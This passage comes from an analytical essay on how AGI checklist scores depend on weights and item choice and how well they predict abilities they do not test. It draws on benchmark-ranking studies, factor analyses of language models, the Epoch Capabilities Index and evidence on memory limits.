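Dropping, merging or splitting the domains can't reverse the order of the two models either, because GPT-5 got at least as many points as GPT-4 on each of the 47 items. Splitting the items themselves might reverse it. For example, both models got 4 of 6 points for producing ideas and words quickly, but they may have earned those points on different tasks.

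Adding new abilities could also change the order, but GPT-4 would need full marks in three new domains where GPT-5 scored zero just to tie.

People with very different views about what matters can therefore agree that GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4 on this list, as long as they accept the item scores. They can still disagree about whether GPT-5 is at 57% or leads by 30 points.

This agreement may not hold when each system leads in at least one domain, for example when System A is better at reasoning and System B has a better memory.

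| | Reasoning | Memory | Total with equal weights | Total with 30% on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 60% | 48% |
| System B | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 55% | 57% |

System A scores higher than System B when reasoning has more than 43% of the weight, and lower when reasoning has less. Which order is more correct depends on what the systems are for.

Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 17 tests that Fourati used, so choosing different tests from that set would not reverse their order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.2%, but each led on some of the tests, so a different selection could put Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead.

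| Tests included | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 56.5% | 55.2% |
| Without ScreenSpot-Pro, on understanding computer screens | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Without τ²-bench, on using software tools | 54.7% | 55.2% |

Dropping any one of the other 15 tests leaves Claude in front. A tester can see how the order depends on the weights by applying the same formula to the differences between two systems' scores. Claude's average lead is 1.3 points, with a standard deviation of 3.1 under uniform random weights, so Gemini comes out ahead in about a third of the sets of weights.

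### When weights matter less

Rankings depend less on the weights when systems that do well on one item also tend to do well on the others. If a group of systems ranks in nearly the same order on mathematics and reasoning, moving weight from one to the other has little effect on their overall ranking.

Suppose that ten domains have equal variances across a group of systems, and that every pair of domains correlates at r. The correlation between the equally weighted total and a total with some other set of weights is:

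√[(r + (1 − r) / 10) / (r + (1 − r) × Q)]

Q is the sum of the squared weights. It is 0.10 for equal weights and averages about 0.18 for weights drawn with the stick method.

| Correlation between domains (r) | Correlation between the two totals |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.996 |

Even with a correlation of only 0.3 between domains, two people using quite different weights would rank most systems similarly. The psychologists Howard Wainer, in 1976, and Robyn Dawes, in 1979, made the related argument that a formula for predicting people's performance often works nearly as well with equal weights as with carefully estimated ones, as long as each item counts in the right direction.

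This is reassuring about rankings but not about totals, because a correlation doesn't depend on the level of the scores. Suppose three systems score 60%, 80% and 100% in mathematics and 10%, 30% and 50% in memory. The two domains are perfectly correlated, so the systems keep the same order under any weights. But the best system's total is 75% with equal weights and 95% with 90% of the weight on mathematics. Anyone judging how far that system is from AGI still has to choose between the two totals.

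A high correlation across a wide range of systems is also little evidence of how two nearly tied systems should be ranked. Weak and strong models may be far enough apart that any weights would put them in the same order, while the top two may have different strengths and nearly the same average, so their order could depend on the weights.

### Early studies of AI benchmark suites

AI researchers have run similar checks on benchmark suites, which combine several tests into one ranking. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argued that a method can win partly because it suits the tasks researchers happen to use. They took the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks, and ranked the models again on different subsets of the tasks. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, six different models came first at least once, and almost 60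 of the rankings differed in the order of the top three.

They found a similar problem with Long Range Arena, a suite that tests models on long inputs. The model with the best overall score didn't come first on any of the tasks they listed. Leaving out a task that involves following paths in images put a different model first. Leaving out one on nested lists of operations put a third model first, which wasn't in the overall top three.

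One study ranked 32 models on each of the 19 tasks in a vision suite and compared each ranking with the overall ranking. The Kendall correlation averaged about 0.60 and was negative for some tasks. This measure is 1 when two rankings are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, 0.60 means that 80% of pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings.

These results give a range of possible rankings, but don't show how likely each one is. Using a random half of SuperGLUE is also a harsher test than dropping one task. Still, the model that ranks first on a suite isn't necessarily the best for a particular job, so someone choosing a model should look at the tasks closest to their own.

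Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, imagined replacing some of the correct answers in each task with random ones, and searched for the amounts of noise that would change the overall ranking of models most. This noise shrinks the differences between models on a task without changing their expected order on it, so it affects the overall ranking in the same way as lowering the task's weight.

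They compared this sensitivity with each suite's "diversity", meaning how much the ranking of the models varied from task to task. Diversity is 0 if every task gives the same ranking and 1 if the rankings look random.

| Suite | Diversity | Pairs of models that changed order | Largest move, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE, an earlier language suite | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
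| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Zhang and Hardt used the top 100 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had six tasks ranging from common sense to mathematics. A move of 86% means one model shifted about 85 places. Their search could reduce a task's weight to almost nothing, a weighting few people would defend. When every task had to keep at least half of its original answers, 13% of model pairs changed order and the largest move was about 45 places.

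Across the seven suites tested this way, greater diversity was associated with greater sensitivity. This is a problem for an AGI checklist, which is meant to cover different abilities. Ten versions of the same mathematics test could produce a very stable ranking, but they would not measure memory.

### Rankings that depend on other models

Some suites add up wins instead of scores. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which it beats another model on a task. Zhang and Hardt show that with this method, adding a new model can change the ranking of the existing ones, even if their results stay the same.

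In one example, three models are compared in pairs on nine tasks. Models A and B have ten wins each, and C has seven. A fourth model, D, is then added and loses to B on all nine tasks but to A on only six. B now has 19 wins and A has 16, so B takes the lead without having improved.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found this in real results in *Beyond Arrow*. They ranked 15 language models on a history test by averaging each model's rank for accuracy, speed and output length. Then they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all of them but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus lost a place on speed and fell from third to fifth overall, behind GPT-3.5, which was faster than Llama 2 and so kept its place on speed. They found changes of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a large knowledge test.

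The AGI Score avoids this problem because its pass marks don't depend on which other AI systems someone has tested. GPT-5's score would stay at 57% no matter how many new models came out.

One advantage of win rates is that they can be harder to rig than average scores. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it at the top of a ranking. On a suite of 24 reasoning tasks with 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks when the ranking used average scores and 22 when it used win rates. This is probably because a very large gain on one task can make up for small losses on many others in an average, while a win counts the same whatever its margin. A list maker worried about cheating might therefore prefer to rank models by win rate.

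### Recent tests of item choice

Several papers from 2026 use checks similar to the procedure above. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a suite of six language-model tests and more than 4,500 models. The model that ranked first overall ranked 441st on the mathematics test. Rankings based on only four of the tests had Kendall correlations with the full ranking of 0.76 to 0.94, depending on which four were used. When the suite was cut to three tests, chosen because they were largely independent of one another, five of the original top ten models stayed in the top ten.

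The same paper drew 10,000 sets of random weights from Dirichlet distributions. Its measure of the ranking's fragility rose from 12% with α = 10 to 63% with α = 0.1, a setting that usually puts most of the weight on one or two tests. It concluded that the choice of tests affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. But dropping a test is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the two effects are hard to separate, and comparing them depends on how far the tester lets the weights vary.

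Other rankings have held up better. *FinTrace* (2026) ranks models that use software tools for long financial tasks by averaging nine measures. A language model grades six of them, so its judgements make up two-thirds of the weight. Giving those six a combined weight equal to that of the other three only swapped the models in eighth and ninth place. The top seven also stayed in order when the testers dropped individual measures. This is good evidence that the weights didn't decide which model came first, although all the variations drew on the same nine measures.

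The choice of questions matters most when scores are close. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) examined models from different families that scored within one percentage point of each other. DIF, or differential item functioning, occurs when two groups with similar overall ability perform differently on a particular question. The researchers rescored the models after reducing the influence of such questions. The overall rankings stayed stable, but on four of five benchmarks, near-tied models changed places more often than they did in matched random comparisons. A lead of less than one percentage point is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

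Researchers also want smaller suites, since running every task is expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that random subsets of tasks usually preserved the order of AI agents quite well. In the worst case, on a science coding test called SciCode, the rank correlation with the full test was −0.19, meaning the subset tended slightly to reverse the order. Subsets of medium-difficulty tasks were safer, with a worst correlation of 0.56. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) similarly treats choosing datasets as a search for a small set that keeps the ranking the same.

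Choosing medium tasks works well for ranking systems, but it would be a mistake for a checklist that measures distance from AGI. Like principal component analysis, this method favours items that separate the systems. Someone comparing only GPT-4 and GPT-5 would therefore drop memory storage, which doesn't separate them, and GPT-5's total would rise to 63%.

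## Checking whether scores predict abilities they do not test

People who use a checklist score usually want to know how well a system will do on tasks that aren't on the list. To check whether the score helps, a tester can calculate a total from some tasks, use it to predict results on others, and measure the errors. Psychologists say that a score that predicts well has predictive validity, a term that also covers predicting later results.

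A tester can run a small version of this test on the AGI Score by hiding one of GPT-5's ten domain scores and guessing it from the average of the other nine.

| Hidden domain | Guess | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Auditory processing | 5.7 | 6 |
| Mathematics | 5.2 | 10 |
| Long-term memory storage | 6.3 | 0 |

Across all ten domains, guesses based on the other nine scores miss by 3.0 points on average, which is worse than the 2.7 points from guessing 5 every time. To allow for some domains being harder than others, the tester can start from GPT-4's score in the hidden domain and add GPT-5's average gain over GPT-4 in the other nine. With guesses capped at 10, this method lowers the average miss to 2.5 points, only slightly better than guessing 5 every time.

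Two systems are too few for a fair test, and researchers have rarely tested AGI checklists this way on more than two. Most of the evidence comes from benchmark composites, which combine results from ordinary AI tests into one or a few numbers. Much of it is reported as R², which compares the squared errors of a set of predictions with those from always guessing the average. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than guessing the average, and a negative value means they are worse.

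### A shared factor across models

A checklist's total score can predict an untested ability only if the two tend to rise and fall together. Researchers use factor analysis to look for this pattern, with AI models as the test-takers instead of people. If three tests depend on one shared factor and have nothing else in common, that factor alone explains any correlations among their scores.

| Test | Loading | Loading squared |
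|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Coding | 0.7 | 0.49 |

A test's squared loading is the share of the variance in models' scores on that test that the factor explains. The squared loadings average 0.65, so the factor explains 65% of the variance across the tests. If a fourth test, in science, had a loading of 0.8, someone who knew each model's position on the factor could explain 64% of the variance in science scores without giving the test.

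Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a factor about this strong. For the published version, they downloaded results in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. After removing near-duplicates, they had 591 models and 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. In people, the average correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50 and the general factor explains 40% to 50%.

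The comparison with people isn't entirely fair. Many of the AI tests had hundreds of questions, which reduces the random error that weakens correlations. None of them covered vision, short-term memory or speed, and tests that resemble one another tend to correlate more. In people, for example, verbal tests correlate with one another at 0.55 to 0.60.

Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower abilities from CHC theory below the general factor: reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. That statistical model failed, producing negative variances, which are impossible. After trying other structures, they settled on a general factor plus a factor that combined knowledge with reading and writing. Because they chose this structure after seeing the data, it should be tested on new AI models. The failure of the original model gives no support to the idea that a list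 of human abilities describes how AI models differ. It also doesn't prove that the four abilities are inseparable in AI, since two of the three reasoning tests were really mathematics tests.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), an earlier analysis of 29 models, found three abilities instead of one dominant factor. Each ability related differently to model size and to training to follow instructions, so a change that improved one could harm another. However, Kearns (2026) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

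Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used principal component analysis on scores from 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The first component explained 78.3% of the variance across 27 base models, which have had only general training, and 70.8% across 26 chat models. The chat-model figure adds little to the fact that the tests correlate. The average correlation in chat models was 0.675. If every pair of the 12 tests correlated at exactly that level, the first component would explain (1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12 = 70% of the variance.

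Results on tests outside the component are more useful for judging prediction. Ren and colleagues compared each chat model's position on the component with its results elsewhere to find out whether supposed safety tests measured general capability. The rank correlation was 0.79 with MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations, and 0.62 with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A composite built mostly from exam-style questions therefore gave a fair idea of which chatbots people would prefer.

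### From correlation to a hierarchy of abilities

A shared factor doesn't show whether improving one ability would improve another. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, using the results of more than 1,500 models on six tests. Many of these models are variants that developers made by further training the same base model. A strong base model can raise all its variants' scores, so Jin and colleagues analysed each base model's variants separately and looked for a structure that fitted them all.

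The researchers found that general problem-solving affects how well a model follows instructions, which in turn affects its advanced mathematics. They inferred these links from data, whereas experts drew the arrows on Cremer and Whittlestone's map. But the inference assumes that the effects of abilities are linear and additive, and that abilities contribute to the tests in the same way for every base model.

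Jin and colleagues' main analysis covered variants of four base models. When they added two more base models, the first ability became a trade-off between reasoning and following instructions, so the first arrow is doubtful. The second arrow held up, and they also tested it directly. They trained three models on about 500 examples of following instructions, and the models' scores on hard mathematics problems rose.

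Direct tests like this are much better evidence than correlations, because the researchers changed one ability and measured another. But they suspect that some of the gain came from following the test's instructions better, without any improvement in mathematical reasoning. If so, the arrow represents a link between two test scores more than a link between two abilities. Anyone using it to argue that following instructions is a precursor of mathematical ability would first have to rule this out.

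### The compute objection

Larger models trained on more data tend to do better on almost everything. Unrelated abilities could therefore improve together because they all depend on compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Similarly, height and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age.

If reading and mathematics scores each correlated at 0.8 with training compute and shared no other cause, they would correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and an analyst would find a strong shared factor. Among models trained with the same compute, the two scores would not correlate.

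Kearns tried a version of this check on 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that could be predicted from the model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the adjustable values in a neural network). Size therefore explains only part of the correlation. Training compute could explain some of the rest, because two models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts of text.

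Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is best understood as a proxy for size. The results support a weaker claim, because size explained only about 47% of the differences between models on that factor in a standard analysis. How dominant the factor looks also depends partly on the scale of the scores. In the standard analysis, it accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. When Kearns converted the scores to a scale that stretches differences near the top and bottom, two large factors replaced it, with 41% and 37%, even in the version that left out model size.

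A strong link between scores and compute wouldn't rule out a general ability. Extra compute might produce a general ability that raises scores on every task, or it might raise each score separately. Both would produce the same correlations, and subtracting the effect of compute would also remove the effect of the general ability. To tell these two cases apart, researchers would have to train a model on one kind of task and see whether it improved on very different ones.

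For someone who only wants predictions, the distinction matters less as long as developers keep making models in similar ways, but it matters when they change their training methods. If a company trains a small model intensively on mathematics, the model's mathematics score will poorly predict its knowledge of history. A composite is also worth calculating only if it predicts better than compute does, and in Ren and colleagues' results it didn't. Compute had a correlation of 0.80 with MT-Bench and 0.62 with Chatbot Arena, almost the same as the component's, although the researchers had compute estimates for only 21 of the 26 chat models.

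### Predicting a hidden task

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a way to predict how models will perform on new tasks from their existing results. Ordinary scaling laws describe how one family of models improves with more compute, and fitting one requires training models of many sizes. Ruan and colleagues instead used about 100 models that were already public.

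Ruan and colleagues start with a table of models and test scores. They use principal component analysis to reduce each model's row to a few numbers, which they treat as its capabilities. As Kearns describes it, the table had seven tests and 77 models, and three components explained about 97% of the variance, with the first alone explaining about 80%. Ruan and colleagues then fit an S-shaped curve that converts the capabilities into a score on a new task. They fit the curve to weaker models and use it to predict the scores of stronger ones. They assume that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capabilities.

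"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" (2024) reports that several abilities thought to emerge suddenly followed smooth curves that could be predicted from small models. It also reports that scores on simpler tests, without any agent tasks, precisely predicted how well models such as GPT-4 worked as agents, carrying out tasks over several steps. This is encouraging for checklists, because agent tasks are closer to real work than exam questions are. But agents now attempt much longer tasks than they did in 2024, and a curve that fitted the earlier tasks may not fit the longer ones.

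Kearns tested the same approach by hiding one BIG-Bench Hard task at a time. Kearns derived the capabilities from the other 18 tasks, fitted the curve to the weakest 80% of scores on the hidden task, and compared three ways of predicting the strongest 20%. The errors below are squared and on a transformed scale, so only their relative sizes are meaningful.

| Predictor | Average error over 19 tasks | Error on the middle task |
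|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters alone | 3.56 | 1.76 |
| Principal components, as Ruan and colleagues use them | 1.47 | 0.68 |
| Kearns's factors, which allow for model size and test error | 1.16 | 0.53 |

Both composites predicted performance better than the number of parameters did on all 19 tasks. This is the best evidence here that a composite can reflect more than model size. Kearns's factors did better than principal components on 12 tasks, but chance could easily have produced the difference in average error.

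The errors also varied a lot between tasks. The two composites had errors of about 10 and 6 on Temporal Sequences, compared with about 0.1 on Logical Deduction, so a low average error doesn't guarantee a low error on a particular task. All 19 tasks were multiple-choice questions in text, so the hidden task was never as different from the others as memory storage is from mathematics.

### Predicting single questions from their demands

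A composite of test scores predicts how a model will do on a whole task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) presents a method for predicting whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. It uses 18 scales to measure what a question demands, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, scientific knowledge and understanding other people's minds. According to *Scales++* (2025), which reuses 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions, GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on each scale using a written rubric.

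Suppose a question about a legal contract demands level 4 logical reasoning and level 2 social science knowledge. A model that usually succeeds at level 4 reasoning but fails at level 2 social science will probably get this question wrong. The method uses a model's past results to estimate its ability on each scale, and trains a separate program, called an assessor, to predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly, given the question's demands. The paper reports high predictive power both for questions like those the assessor was trained on and for new tasks and benchmarks.

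The design suits an AGI checklist better than factor analysis does, because people name the abilities in advance, as they do for a checklist, and a model's ability levels don't depend on which other models were tested. A checklist maker could rate the demands of real jobs on the same scales and compare those ratings with a system's cognitive profile, without adding the profile up into a single score.

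The ratings are the weak point because GPT-4o might not notice that a question depends on an ability it lacks. A tester can have people rate a sample of the questions, but agreement would show only that the ratings are consistent. To find out whether the ratings are right, the tester would have to check whether models weak in an ability fail the questions rated as demanding it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

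The best-known composite is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, which is meant to compare models across several years. This is difficult because old tests become too easy for new models, and new tests are too hard for old ones. The data had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

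The method estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together:

score = S(slope × (ability − difficulty))

S is the S-shaped curve S(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope measures how quickly scores on the test rise with ability.

In the published estimates, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. The table shows the formula's predictions for two made-up tests, each with a slope of 3.

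| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 2 | 23% | 88% | 64 points |
| Difficulty 3 | 1% | 26% | 24 points |

To fit the formula, a computer starts with the same ability for every model and the same difficulty for every test, then adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that link their tests. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predictions, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one test, WinoGrande, to zero. They also fix its slope. The public index uses the same method with different units.

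The designers of a checklist choose its weights before testing, whereas a test's influence on the index depends on the data. A small change in ability moves a model's score about 13 times as much when the score is 50% as when it is 98%, so a test that the model has nearly mastered has little effect on its estimated ability. People still have to pick the tests for the index, and splitting a test into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight.

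The two methods also differ in how they score a test that every model fails. If every model scored zero on long-term memory storage, the index would rate the memory test as very hard and barely lower its estimates of the models' abilities. Each model would lose 10 points on the AGI Score. The index is better for comparing models, but no value on it represents AGI, so it can't show how close a model is to AGI.

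Ho and colleagues tested the index against METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model can complete at a chosen success rate. The researchers fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models with known horizons, and tested the line on the rest.

| Predictor | R² on the remaining models |
|---|---|
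| Index | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond, a science test | 0.75 |
| Median of 18 single tests | 0.62 |

The index predicted time horizons better than a typical single test did. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had an R² of 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and a high R² is easier to get by luck with so few models. SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, had a negative R².

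Even with an R² of 0.85, predicted time horizons can be wrong by a large amount in hours. On the fitted line, an increase of 0.2 in ability roughly doubles the time horizon, and the ten best models were all within about 0.2 of one another. The index can separate an old model from a new one much more reliably than it can separate current models from one another. Its ability estimates and the time horizons also rise over time, so release dates alone might predict the horizons fairly well. A tougher test would compare models released within a few months of each other.

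Ho and colleagues also report that their formula matches scores on individual tests quite well, with an average R² of 0.81 for tests with more than 40 results. They used those scores to help fit the formula, so the match shows how well one number summarises known results and is weaker evidence of how well it predicts new ones.

The formula's errors differ by model family. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component in similar data and a second, borderline one associated with doing better on agent tasks and worse on vision and mathematics.

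### Running the test on an AGI checklist

These results apply only partly to AGI checklists, because the composites consist mostly of tests that language models can take in text, while an AGI checklist includes music, reaction time and memory over several days. Several of the studies also draw on the same Hugging Face leaderboards, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with independent data. The studies best support predictions between school-like abilities, such as using a mathematics score to predict a science score. They do not justify assuming that the same score predicts whether a system will remember last week's meeting.

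A checklist maker who wants to know can run the test directly.

1. Score several dozen systems from different companies, including weak ones, and keep the raw results as well as the points.
2. Before seeing the scores, choose some tasks that aren't on the list, such as handling a week of customer complaints.
3. Use some of the systems to fit the link between the total and the new tasks, and predict the results for the rest. Keep all of a company's models in the same group, so that the test doesn't just show that siblings are alike.
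4. Make the same predictions from compute, from release date, and from the best single item.
5. Repeat the comparison using only the strongest systems.

The fourth step shows whether the checklist was worth using. If predictions from the total score are off by 11 percentage points on average and predictions from release date are off by 12, the tester has learned little from the other items. The domain scores might still predict much better than the total, which would be a reason to report the profile.

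The last step matters because correlations shrink when the systems are similar. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.73, as in Ilić and Gignac's data, and the scores follow a bell curve. Among models in the top 10% on the first test, the correlation would be about 0.40. This may help explain why one general factor can dominate across hundreds of models, while the top 100 models on a leaderboard in Zhang and Hardt's study changed order so much from task to task. Claims about approaching AGI concern the strongest systems, and total scores are least able to predict how those systems will do on another test.

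The same test could help settle the dispute over how to combine the domain scores. A tester could calculate the plain average, geometric mean and minimum of each system's scores, then see which best predicts success on long projects.

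## Comparing past scores and forecasts with later progress

A checklist score that predicts how today's systems will do on other tests may still be a poor predictor of later progress. To test whether it predicts progress, researchers have to finalize the scores and name the result they should predict before later results come in. They also need to score enough systems to rule out luck.

Too few systems have an AGI Score to test whether it tracks other measures of progress. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 and GPT-5, and their website for the score still listed only those two in August 2026. Other people may have scored newer models, but their results are hard to find. With only two systems, any two measures that both rose correlate perfectly, even if they are unrelated.

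A few more systems would not be enough. If two unrelated measures follow bell curves, their correlation among five systems will be above 0.88 or below -0.88 about one time in 20. With 20 systems, that threshold falls to 0.44 in either direction. Most measures of AI also rise with time, so a tester should compare gains as well as levels, checking whether the systems that gained most on the checklist later gained most on the outcome.

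The Epoch Capabilities Index suits this comparison because Epoch AI gives dated scores for a long line of leading models, including 144.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. Most of the scores have a range of uncertainty. Ratings that use broad levels change too rarely to be useful here. DeepMind's scale rated the best language models of 2023 as Emerging, and Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the 2025 update still rated the best models that way.

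People rarely write down a checklist and then grade a later system against it, but the consultancy Forrester did. In August 2025, it defined AGI as software that pursues goals on its own across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building software tools. It expected a first, "competent" stage between 2026 and 2030. In September 2026, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached this stage.

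Forrester wrote its criteria in advance but didn't apply them strictly. It found that Astra built new tools but kept what it learned for only one session and collaborated unreliably, yet it declared that the first stage had arrived. That stage also requires a system to carry out related tasks over several days, and Forrester's verdict gives no result for that. Forrester was also grading its own forecast. It says the stage arrived a year earlier than anybody thought possible, although its forecast range included 2026.

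### Gains above the ceiling

GPT-5 got 10 out of 10 in mathematics, so no later model can score higher in that domain. One of the sample calculus questions is to find the value of k that makes an integral equal 1, an exercise for a first calculus course. When Epoch AI released the research-level problems of FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, a month before GPT-5 came out, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, according to *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*, a running log by the AI adviser Alan D. Thompson (2020–2026).

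The two results come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a new version that corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If 42% of the Tier 4 problems had errors, and every error made a right answer count as wrong, a model that scored 5% would have scored about 9% on a correct set. The corrections therefore explain very little of the rise.

None of this progress can appear in the AGI Score, because every model that does at least as well as GPT-5 in mathematics gets the same 10 points. A model that can pass a calculus exam and one that can solve research problems get the same total if they tie in the other nine domains. For the same reason, the mathematics score can't be used to predict which later models will be good at research.

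Reading and writing has reached its maximum too, and general knowledge is one point short. These three domains accounted for 11 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, and they can add only one more. The score could therefore rise more slowly after GPT-5 even if AI improved just as fast.

Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they never meant to measure research mathematics. Their target is the abilities that well-educated people often have, not a superhuman combination of everyone's skills. They already describe current systems as far smarter than people on some tasks. They also use separate names for more advanced systems, such as "Recursive AI" for one that can do all AI research without people.

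This is a good defence of the score as a test of whether a system matches an educated adult. But people also use the score to follow progress, and the ceiling seriously limits that use. A model could advance from solving exam questions to writing publishable proofs without gaining a point, yet gain one for a more natural synthetic voice. Testers can reduce the problem by also reporting results on a harder test for each domain that has reached its maximum score.

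Thompson's log has a similar ceiling because its target is an average person. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6% on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions on which nine people had averaged 83.7%. Thompson wrote that average people no longer reliably beat the best models on any public text-only test. He left his percentage unchanged when GPT-6 Astra came out the same month.

### The memory bottleneck

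Later events can also test Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that long prompts can't replace long-term memory in work that builds on days or weeks of experience. They suggest that a real memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

In the article *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) put the limit at weeks or months. Adam Khoja also co-wrote the AGI Score paper, which came out the same month. An agent that kept a three-day job on track would count against the paper's version of the claim but not the article's.

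METR's time horizons, here at a 50% success rate, seem to bear on this.

| Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The GPT-5 figure comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which predates a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

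The sixteen-hour figure is the time a person would need, and a model may finish much sooner and have far less to remember. So models may not have reached the lengths at which the paper expected long prompts to fail, even though sixteen hours is two working days. METR's tasks are also mostly self-contained, while an employee's work in the second week depends on what happened in the first. Time horizons could therefore keep rising even if models still scored zero for memory storage.

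Longer projects are better evidence, but the details are often missing. Google reports that it used Gemini 4 Argon to move codebases of up to 800,000 lines from C and C++ to Rust. Thompson's summary leaves out how long the work took and how closely people supervised it. Code is also an unusually easy case for a system without long-term memory, because an agent can open the files to see what it did last week.

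Stored pictures can help in the same way. Researchers at Stanford and Caltech had GPT-6 Astra control a humanoid robot in a kitchen it had never seen. When someone asked for medicine that was out of view, the system searched images saved while the robot explored and found the right drawer. External memory can clearly help a lot when a system needs to remember a file or a location, but neither example tests whether it can preserve skill or judgement.

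Other evidence from 2026 suggests that the bottleneck remains. Astra got its best results on the ARC-AGI-3 games with OpenAI's memory features, but Forrester points out that what it learned disappeared when the run ended. The 80,000 Hours episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes a segment on how AI still struggles to run a business. Poor memory could explain some of that difficulty, since a manager has to remember promises and mistakes, but so could poor judgement.

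Developers have also begun to work on the bottleneck directly. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, said in March 2026 that it could use users' responses to train and release an improved version of its model as often as every five hours. The model learns from experience this way, but from the combined responses of many users, so it wouldn't necessarily remember one customer's project.

A method that Google Research presented in October 2026 comes closer to what the AGI Score tests. The model first stores new information in a fast short-term memory, then moves it into its long-term parameters during an offline "sleep" phase. In Google's tests, it learned two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other and remembered both, whereas rival methods lost the earlier one. To see whether this would earn points for memory storage, a tester would have to tell such a model a story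 and ask about it two days later.

The paper's claim about prompts needs its own test. A tester could give an agent a month-long job and let it keep its notes and files, give a second copy the same job but wipe its notes every night, and hire people to do the job too. If the agent with notes kept up with the people as well in the fourth week as in the first, external memory would be enough for that job. The tester would have to record every time a supervisor stepped in, because a supervisor who reminds the agent what it decided last week is acting as its memory.

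### Fourati's comparison with ARC-AGI-2

Fourati's stricter way of combining the domain scores gives GPT-5 a score of 24%, compared with 58% from the plain average he used. To support the lower figure, he cited ARC-AGI-2 scores of about 10% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and about 18% for the Pro version. For GPT-4, he compared the 7% from his method with a score of about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, another reasoning test. He took these similarities as a sign that his measure reflects general ability more accurately than the average does.

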